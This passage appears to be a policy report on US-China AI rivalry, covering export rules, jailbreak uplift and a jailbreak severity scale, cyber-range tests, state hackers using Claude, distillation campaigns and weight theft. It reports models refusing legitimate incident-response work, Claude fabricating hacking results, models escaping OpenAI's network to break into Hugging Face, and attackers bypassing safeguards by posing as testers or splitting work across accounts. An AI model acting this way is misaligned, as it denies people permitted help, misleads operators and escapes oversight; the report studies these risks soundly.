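Both governments fear AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, and both want to keep valuable technology from a rival. Their rules differ most over remote use. The American order of 12 June barred foreigners from using Fable and Mythos even when the models stayed on American servers. China's draft rules restrict who can hold the technology but leave use over the internet largely unrestricted. The proposed export rules would not stop an American intelligence service from opening an account with a Chinese provider and asking a restricted model to look for flaws in foreign software.

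The draft also leaves foreign developers free to distil Chinese models through their APIs. China probably has less to fear from this than the United States does, since its models are mostly still behind. It has more to lose from turning foreign customers away, because its companies expand abroad by offering cheap and widely available models. Looser rules on use therefore suit China's position and need not mean Beijing trusts foreigners more than Washington does. China might write different rules if it had the leading model.

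Chinese officials came closest to the strong American fear, that one stolen model could decide the contest between states, in the July talks, when they discussed keeping unreleased models in China and treating leaks as a security offence. Leopold Aschenbrenner also worries most about unreleased models. But the ministry publicly justifies the October draft by the risks of misuse and loss of control, and does not mention one country gaining permanent dominance. A government that expected a single model to decide the contest would also be unlikely to make permission to publish one nearly automatic.

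Yuyuan Tantian argues that the United States sorts countries by how far it trusts them and tries to isolate its rivals, and that China instead applies the same objective technical standards to everyone. It cites Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies as an example of the American approach.

The contrast is partly fair. The ministry says the draft is not aimed at any country, and the thresholds apply wherever the buyer is. The June order didn't single out China either, since it excluded all foreigners, including those from allied countries. But the draft is less neutral than Yuyuan Tantian suggests. The ministry promises easier exports for joint projects among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, agreed in July to set up with China. The registration form asks for the destination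 country, and licensing officials could treat some destinations more strictly than others. Yuyuan Tantian itself expects the system to help officials identify and block particular transfers that threaten national security.

Xi's charge of overstretching is strongest against the June order. It is weaker against export controls in general, because his government now defends its own controls as normal international practice. Rong also sees the list as a bargaining chip for negotiations over AI, as the United States extends its restrictions from advanced chips to more of the supply chain. If Beijing uses the list that way, it will be harder to tell whether it is raising a genuine security concern or taking a negotiating position, a doubt that Chinese officials also have about Washington.

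### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have kept talking while adding restrictions. After President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance. In September they set up the dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

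The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models illustrates how such a channel could be used. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have traced the intrusion to an American network and assumed that the US government had ordered it. A quick message from Washington could have prevented a retaliatory attack, but only if OpenAI had noticed what its models had done and told the US government, and Beijing had believed the explanation.

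The two governments still disagree over access to models despite the channel. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and Beijing calls the accusation "groundless". When China's commerce ministry published its draft a month after the channel was set up, it said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. Because neither government gains from an attack that nobody ordered, they may find it easier to cooperate on those risks than on who may use or copy a model.

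## How much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do

The harm from a jailbreak depends on what a hostile agency could already do without it. Uplift is what a model adds to the best tool the user already has. If a jailbroken Fable lists the flaws in an old web server and a free scanner finds the same flaws, the uplift is zero.

An amateur may gain more per task than a state's hackers, who can already do most of the work themselves, but the state can gain more overall. In an invented example, an amateur attacks ten networks a year with a 1% chance of getting into each. A jailbroken model raises that chance to 20%, which takes the amateur from almost no break-ins a year to about two. A state team also attacks ten networks a year and already gets into 60% of them. The model raises its success rate only to 65%, but it also does most of the routine work, so the same staff can attack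 100 networks and go from six break-ins a year to 65. With only ten targets, the higher success rate would add one break-in every two years.

According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

A Chinese intelligence service can already draw on its own staff, any software flaws it has kept secret, and Chinese models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. A jailbroken American model could therefore still add to what the service can do, at least until open-weight models match it at hacking.

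### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and the safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable into four kinds.

| Kind of request | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power plant, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
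| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a precaution. This safety margin comes largely from the low-risk group. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and Anthropic made Fable's wider than that of any earlier model. The blocking can hinder defenders: incident response is on the benign list, but Fable and Opus refused much of Hugging Face's work on a break-in at the company in July.

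Anthropic says Amazon's finding in June went no further than this margin. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, while letting defenders find the rest. The two kinds of flaw are difficult to separate in practice, because nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find until someone finds it.

Most cyberattacks have several stages. The attacker has to find a way in, write an exploit, gain administrator rights, move to other machines and take the data without setting off an alarm. A narrow jailbreak that helps with only one stage leaves an amateur stuck at the next. A state's hackers can do the other stages themselves, so a narrow jailbreak might be very useful to them if it unlocked a rare skill, such as finding flaws nobody else can find.

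In 2025 Anthropic described the most worrying universal jailbreaks as techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to Anthropic, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable by 30 June, although outside researchers were still looking.

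### Rating a jailbreak

After Fable returned in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, on which it had worked with partners in Project Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

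- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score requires output as good as an expert's, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. One that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
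- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, when the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or when the company has no quick fix. A jailbreak that adds no capability is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

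Suppose someone posts a prompt online that makes Fable point out flaws in an outdated website plug-in. The prompt works the first time for anybody who copies it, and on several kinds of flaw. But free scanners detect all of those flaws, so the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Suppose that pasting one paragraph into Fable almost always makes it write working exploits for previously unknown flaws in email servers, firewalls and factory control systems. Experts would need weeks to write these exploits themselves, and the paragraph is posted on a public forum. This jailbreak would get the top score on all four criteria and rate CJS-4.

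If an intelligence service had instead spent six months finding that paragraph and kept it secret, the discoverability score would fall to zero or near it. The public would be in less danger because criminals couldn't use the technique, but the service's targets would be in just as much danger. The score for ease of weaponisation can also understate the danger from a state, because a state can hire specialists to operate an awkward jailbreak. A government worried about a rival state should therefore pay most attention to capability gain and breadth, or raise the final rating.

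The scores also change with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that makes a model find it today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

Anthropic called the scale an early draft and hoped others would help turn it into an agreed standard. As a draft, it doesn't commit any government to act or hold back at a given level. It also relies heavily on Anthropic's own argument from June that output other models can produce is no reason for alarm, so someone other than the developer should compare the model's output with that of other models.

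### What models can do with their safeguards off

A jailbreak can't give a model abilities it doesn't have, so tests with the safeguards switched off give the best estimate of how much a perfect jailbreak could unlock.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI.

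By December AISI had a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate systems for corporate, management and research work. The network's defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators, and software on each machine to detect attacks.

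Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no account in the network's Windows domains. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research machines. AISI told the models only this objective. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

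GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking a thousand such networks would cost about $168,000 in model use, which any intelligence service could afford.

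Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. No human or AI defenders watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September onwards. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, though this matters less for judging a group like Volt Typhoon, which already has footholds inside the networks it targets.

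The test also left out things that might have helped an attacker. According to Zorz, the network had no real users to fool with a fake email, and none of the neglected old systems that companies accumulate. AISI thought better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. So even with the safeguards off, the test may have understated what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

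OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale, and AISI considers the model's results consistent with that rating. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests on real software and hardware, reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, "elite".

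AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Its results show a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, but a state's hackers might have got into Zero Energy without any AI. For them, the models might mainly make the attack cheaper and faster.

### State hackers who have used American models

The first well-documented case predates Mythos. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in some cases. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets.

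The hackers got past Claude's safeguards largely by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). This works because real security firms send the same requests. Claude then did up to 90% of the intrusion work, according to Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

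This percentage is a rough guide to how much labour the group saved, but it doesn't measure uplift, because a state-sponsored group could have attacked many of the same targets by hand. If people did only a tenth of the work, the same staff could in principle run ten times as many operations. The real saving was smaller because the hackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

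Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Its activity matched that of hackers Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the hackers also compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers to redirect travellers to servers they controlled. An Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces, according to *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) describes other cases, some tied to China and Yemen, that involved surveillance and weapons software.

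All of these operations used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model that Anthropic described was a case of distillation. So state-linked groups have got useful work out of American models, but these cases don't show what they could do with the strongest ones. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and could only choose from operations it had detected. As Martin points out, it also gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

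On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal API resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency thought the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability", but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

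The rise is recent, and its size is unclear. Earlier in November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both reports could be accurate if attackers were adopting AI faster than total attacks were growing.

Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. An attacker may therefore not need a frontier model to break into a poorly defended company, and jailbreaking such a model would add little. A frontier model's extra ability would matter most against well-defended targets, which are often the ones a state wants.

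### What monitoring and account bans can take back

When Anthropic bans an account, any hackers using it in the middle of an operation lose a tool they had built their work around, and they may have to rebuild that work on another model. Anthropic can also warn the victims, who can then change passwords and remove the intruders. Anthropic's September report includes technical traces of several operations so that other security teams can look for them.

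Banning hackers' accounts doesn't recover stolen documents or close a backdoor into a network. The hackers can also open new accounts through resellers or continue with an open-weight model.

Speed makes this worse, because a provider has to notice a serious jailbreak within hours to prevent most of the damage. In 2025 Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 operation, banning accounts as it identified them. In that time, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra working at its median pace could get through about 15 networks like Zero Energy, and an attacker could run many copies at once.

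Anthropic has promised to start deploying its first countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class. It is setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and it invites researchers to submit jailbreaks through a programme on the security platform HackerOne. These measures depend on somebody reporting the jailbreak. An intelligence service that found one would keep it secret, so Anthropic would have to detect it from how the service used the model.

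### A universal jailbreak in a state's hands

Nobody has publicly documented a state using a universal jailbreak on a model as strong as Mythos 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Based on the AISI test, such a jailbreak would probably let a state attack many more networks with the same effort. It is much less clear whether the state could also break into networks that its own hackers can't.

A direct test would give two equally skilled teams of professional hackers the same well-defended networks to break into. One team would have the unrestricted model, and the other would have every other tool available, including the best open-weight models. The uplift would be the difference in how many networks they entered and how quickly. The networks would need defenders on duty, because a spy who gets in quickly but sets off an alarm may lose access the same day. A group that wants to stay inside a power company's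 network for years cares more about avoiding notice than about saving a few hours.

Another unknown is how long the state could keep using the jailbreak. A universal jailbreak might defeat the classifiers, but Anthropic could still find the misuse when it reviewed stored traffic. The state could make that harder by dividing the work among hundreds of accounts, so that no single conversation looked like an attack. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview in April was reportedly still using it two weeks later, though it wasn't hacking anyone, which gave Anthropic less to notice.

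## What a rival gains from distillation or stolen weights

A state that relies on a jailbreak loses its access once the provider finds and stops the misuse. The provider can't cut off a rival that has its own model, whether the rival trained it on answers from an American company's model or stole the weights.

### How answers become training data

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It might proceed like this:

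1. Staff prepare tens of thousands of tasks, each with a faulty program and a description of what the program should do.
2. They send the tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and save its answers, with its reasoning if they can get it.
3. They run the repaired programs and throw out those that still fail. The teacher can help by removing duplicates and finding mistakes in the reasoning.
4. They train their own model, the student, to reproduce the answers that remain. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
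5. They let the student attempt new tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, which is reinforcement learning. A simple test can grade a short program. For work that no simple test can judge, such as converting a whole codebase to another programming language, the teacher does the grading.

In the fourth step, training adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answer more likely. It minimises

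L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p_θ is the probability that a student with weights θ gives that token. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the tokens it didn't choose, which carry more information. A rival working through an API usually gets only the finished text.

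The reasoning is valuable because the student model can imitate the method as well as the result. Many American developers therefore hide it, though CNAS says users can still trick models into revealing some of it. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step.

DeepSeek has also published one of the clearest experiments on how well distillation works, using its own model as the teacher. Its January 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model, compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. With reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it solved 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%. But DeepSeek had access to R1's full reasoning, and a rival distilling Claude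 would usually get less from each answer.

Mathematics and programming suit distillation because the developer can check the answers before training on them. Broad ability is harder to copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the models rivalled ChatGPT, but they had learned its style better than its knowledge and had improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Chinese developers now start from far stronger models, but a distilled model still learns mainly about the subjects covered by the developer's questions to the original model.

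Safeguards transfer badly too, since a developer collecting useful answers has no reason to keep the refusals.

### The campaigns and the accusations

The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 differed greatly in size.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid politically censored topics |
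| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |

Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Technical details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had hidden their access behind third-party routers.

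The White House made the same accusation on 23 April in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American models' abilities. According to Asia Times, he also conceded that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. He objected that they can match the originals on selected benchmarks at much lower cost, and that their makers can remove the safeguards, according to ASIS International.

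Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to the Senate banking committee. It said operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) adds that Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Spread evenly, the exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so checking accounts one at a time would reveal little.

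By September the reported numbers were larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, aimed at the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. That figure may include some or all of the traffic in the June letter. ClawBeat also describes companies that passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, or bought transcripts of other people's conversations with it. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so Anthropic cannot find it by looking for suspicious users.

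In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to make Kimi K3. He claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between methods of access, but did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge and added that Moonshot had used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2.

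The dates limit what Fable can have contributed to K3. Fable was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot had released K3 by mid-July. Unless Moonshot had another way to get access, it had less than three weeks with Fable. That is enough time to collect examples for fine-tuning, but a model of K3's size must have finished most of its training before Fable went on sale. If the accusation is true, Fable probably improved a nearly complete model.

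The advisory's account of DeepSeek contains a mistake or an omission. It lists American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but data from those two American models can't explain the R1 release that alarmed Washington in January 2025. The advisory is more convincing when it calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because that figure leaves out the cost of data, including data from distillation.

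The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when it published its story on the February disclosure. In July, Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before publication. Alibaba did not reply to the state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The technique is common, but that does not answer the charge that Alibaba's operators used thousands of fake accounts.

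American companies also trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without permission, which makes their complaints about property less persuasive. But this has little bearing on whether distillation strengthens a rival state.

### How much distillation has helped Chinese models

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. CNAS says that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger, but it would be 8 to 21 times as large, and the three companies did not have equal shares. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it got 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than its own R1 dataset. The comparison is much stronger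 for MiniMax, which made about four-fifths of the exchanges.

CNAS also argues that distillation spares Chinese developers' scarce chips, because American ones produce the data. The direct saving looks small. Generating text takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 50 billion active parameters would need about

2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10²² operations

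to write 400 billion tokens. Training such a model on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴, more than 200 times as much. Generation uses chips less efficiently than training, so the real saving is somewhat larger. Even so, the main benefit must be that Claude's answers are better than the student's own, which spares the developer failed attempts and human experts' time.

The three agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. CNAS reaches a similar view, partly by inferring that companies competing so fiercely would be unlikely to spend so much on something that didn't work. It adds that China has a less developed industry for supplying expert-written training data, and quotes a Fudan University researcher saying that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't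 show how much, because companies also pay for small improvements.

Test scores don't establish whether Chinese models gained their skills through distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. This is what one would expect if they had copied the skills that are easiest to distil, but CNAS admits that the pattern would be the same if Chinese developers had simply concentrated on commercially useful skills.

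Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, is more sceptical. He accepts that distillation helps Chinese companies get started on reasoning, but argues that it explains less of their progress than many people in Washington want to believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says that Moonshot independently developed its methods for running many agents together. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

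His view fits the evidence better than the agencies' claim does. The disclosed volumes and the DeepSeek experiment suggest that distillation brings a real gain in programming, reasoning and agentic tasks, mostly in the later stages of training, but not that Chinese companies would have weak models without it. Moonshot says that K3 still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If the government published this finding in detail, it would be stronger evidence than counts of exchanges, because it would show that the copied answers had affected the finished models.

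### Washington's response

In NSTM-4, the US government promised to help companies share information, detect distillation and hold those responsible to account. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described it as the first major American response to the companies' complaints. But it was a statement of policy, and The Next Web noted that it came with no sanctions.

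Congress had already begun work on penalties. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. The bill concerns the extraction of key technical features from closed American models. It would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031.

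H.R. 8283 had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. A separate bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

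The administration could act without either bill. In July Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, and moving to full financial sanctions only if the companies continue. Fedasiuk would punish the large-scale fraud but leave distillation legal. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three large companies and harm everyone else. Under his approach, officials could try to prove specific acts, such as the use of false identities or stolen payment cards.

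The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. This could work on a developer that trains on the answers without checking them. However, any honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

### How well companies guard their weights

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, still the usual starting point on theft, identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. It also proposed five levels of security, each of which should probably stop attackers of a given strength.

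| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
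| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A Chinese operation against the best American model could well belong in the last row. RAND thought that companies could greatly improve their security through measures such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them, but that resisting the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

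Companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes, according to CNAS. Their published commitments still fall short of RAND's top security level. Anthropic said the stronger protections it introduced in May 2025 had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights. The standard behind these protections was meant to stop criminals and most corporate spies, but it expressly did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers or employees working for a foreign government.

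Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, 18 days at ten megabits per second, or about six months at one megabit per second. A slower connection gives the company more time to notice the theft, and after six months it would probably have a better model. The limit fails if the thief can switch it off, send the data by another route or carry away a disk.

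Two incidents in July 2026 raise doubts about OpenAI's defences at the time. The startup Hacktron took over two employees' accounts, and OpenAI's own models escaped from its research network and then broke into Hugging Face. Neither Hacktron nor the models are reported to have taken weights. But stolen weights would also have to get out of OpenAI's network, and a state might use a similar model to help it break in.

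The best-known cases of strong models' weights getting out were leaks, not espionage. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A theft by an intelligence service could remain secret for years, since the thief gains by staying quiet and the company may never notice. Semafor's report of suspected Chinese access to Mythos did not establish how the group got in.

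In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. These agencies can warn a company about operations its own staff would miss, but they can't replace the company's everyday controls over who can copy a file.

The main criminal case concerned know-how. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took documents about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. According to the indictment, over about a year he copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He was also starting an AI company in China. A limit on large transfers would not have stopped him, because thousands of pages take up very little space.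 The case shows that an insider with ordinary access can remove valuable secrets for months, but it provides little evidence of how hard it would be to steal weights.

Prosecutors could try Ding because he lived in California. According to Just Security, indictments would probably do little against people in China who distil American models, and courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets.

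### One copy is cheap, but thousands of agents are not

A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills two terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need

2,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 14.2

or 15 chips. Servers usually hold eight, so a thief would probably use two servers with 16 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $35,000 a month. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 20 chips. A Chinese company might not even have to smuggle them. In January 2026 the US government began to consider H200 sales to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse.

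Each agent also needs memory for the documents, code and notes it is working on. On 16 chips, the weights leave 256 gigabytes free, enough for about 25 agents if each uses ten gigabytes. Doubling to 32 chips makes room for about 250 agents, because the weights are already loaded and all the added memory is free.

| Use of the stolen model | Chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with about 25 agents | 16 | $420,000 |
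| 10,000 agents | 1,280 | $34 million |
| 100 million agents, as in Amodei's military example | 12.8 million | $336 billion |

These figures cover memory only, and agents that have to work quickly would need more chips. A hacking unit could do a great deal with the first row. A government could pay for the second row, though a Chinese AI company would have to take those 1,280 chips from its customers or its own training. No thief could come close to the third row with a set of stolen files.

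### How long a stolen model keeps its value

Suppose a rival is six months behind and steals today's best American model. Call that model level 0, and suppose that American companies advance one level each month. The rival's own best model is at level −6. If its research keeps pace with American research, its own model reaches level t − 6 after t months. The stolen model's advantage over the rival's own is then

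0 − (t − 6) = 6 − t months

which falls to zero after six months.

| Months after the theft | Best American model | Rival's own best model | Best model the rival can use | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 (stolen) | None |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 (stolen) | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 (either) | 6 months |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 (its own) | 6 months |

A rival that steals a model's weights catches up on the day of the theft and then falls behind again. Six months can still be long enough to do lasting harm, because hackers can stay in a network after the model they used to break in is out of date.

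The result changes if the stolen model speeds up the rival's research. Let s be the rival's new pace, with American companies still advancing one level a month. Its own model then reaches level s × t − 6. At s = 1.5, it matches the stolen model after four months instead of six. After six months it is at level 3, and its lag has halved to three months. If the speed-up ends there, because the rival would by then have had an equally good research assistant of its own anyway, the lag stays at three months. If the rival could keep up the faster pace, it would catch the Americans after

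6 ÷ (s − 1) = 12 months.

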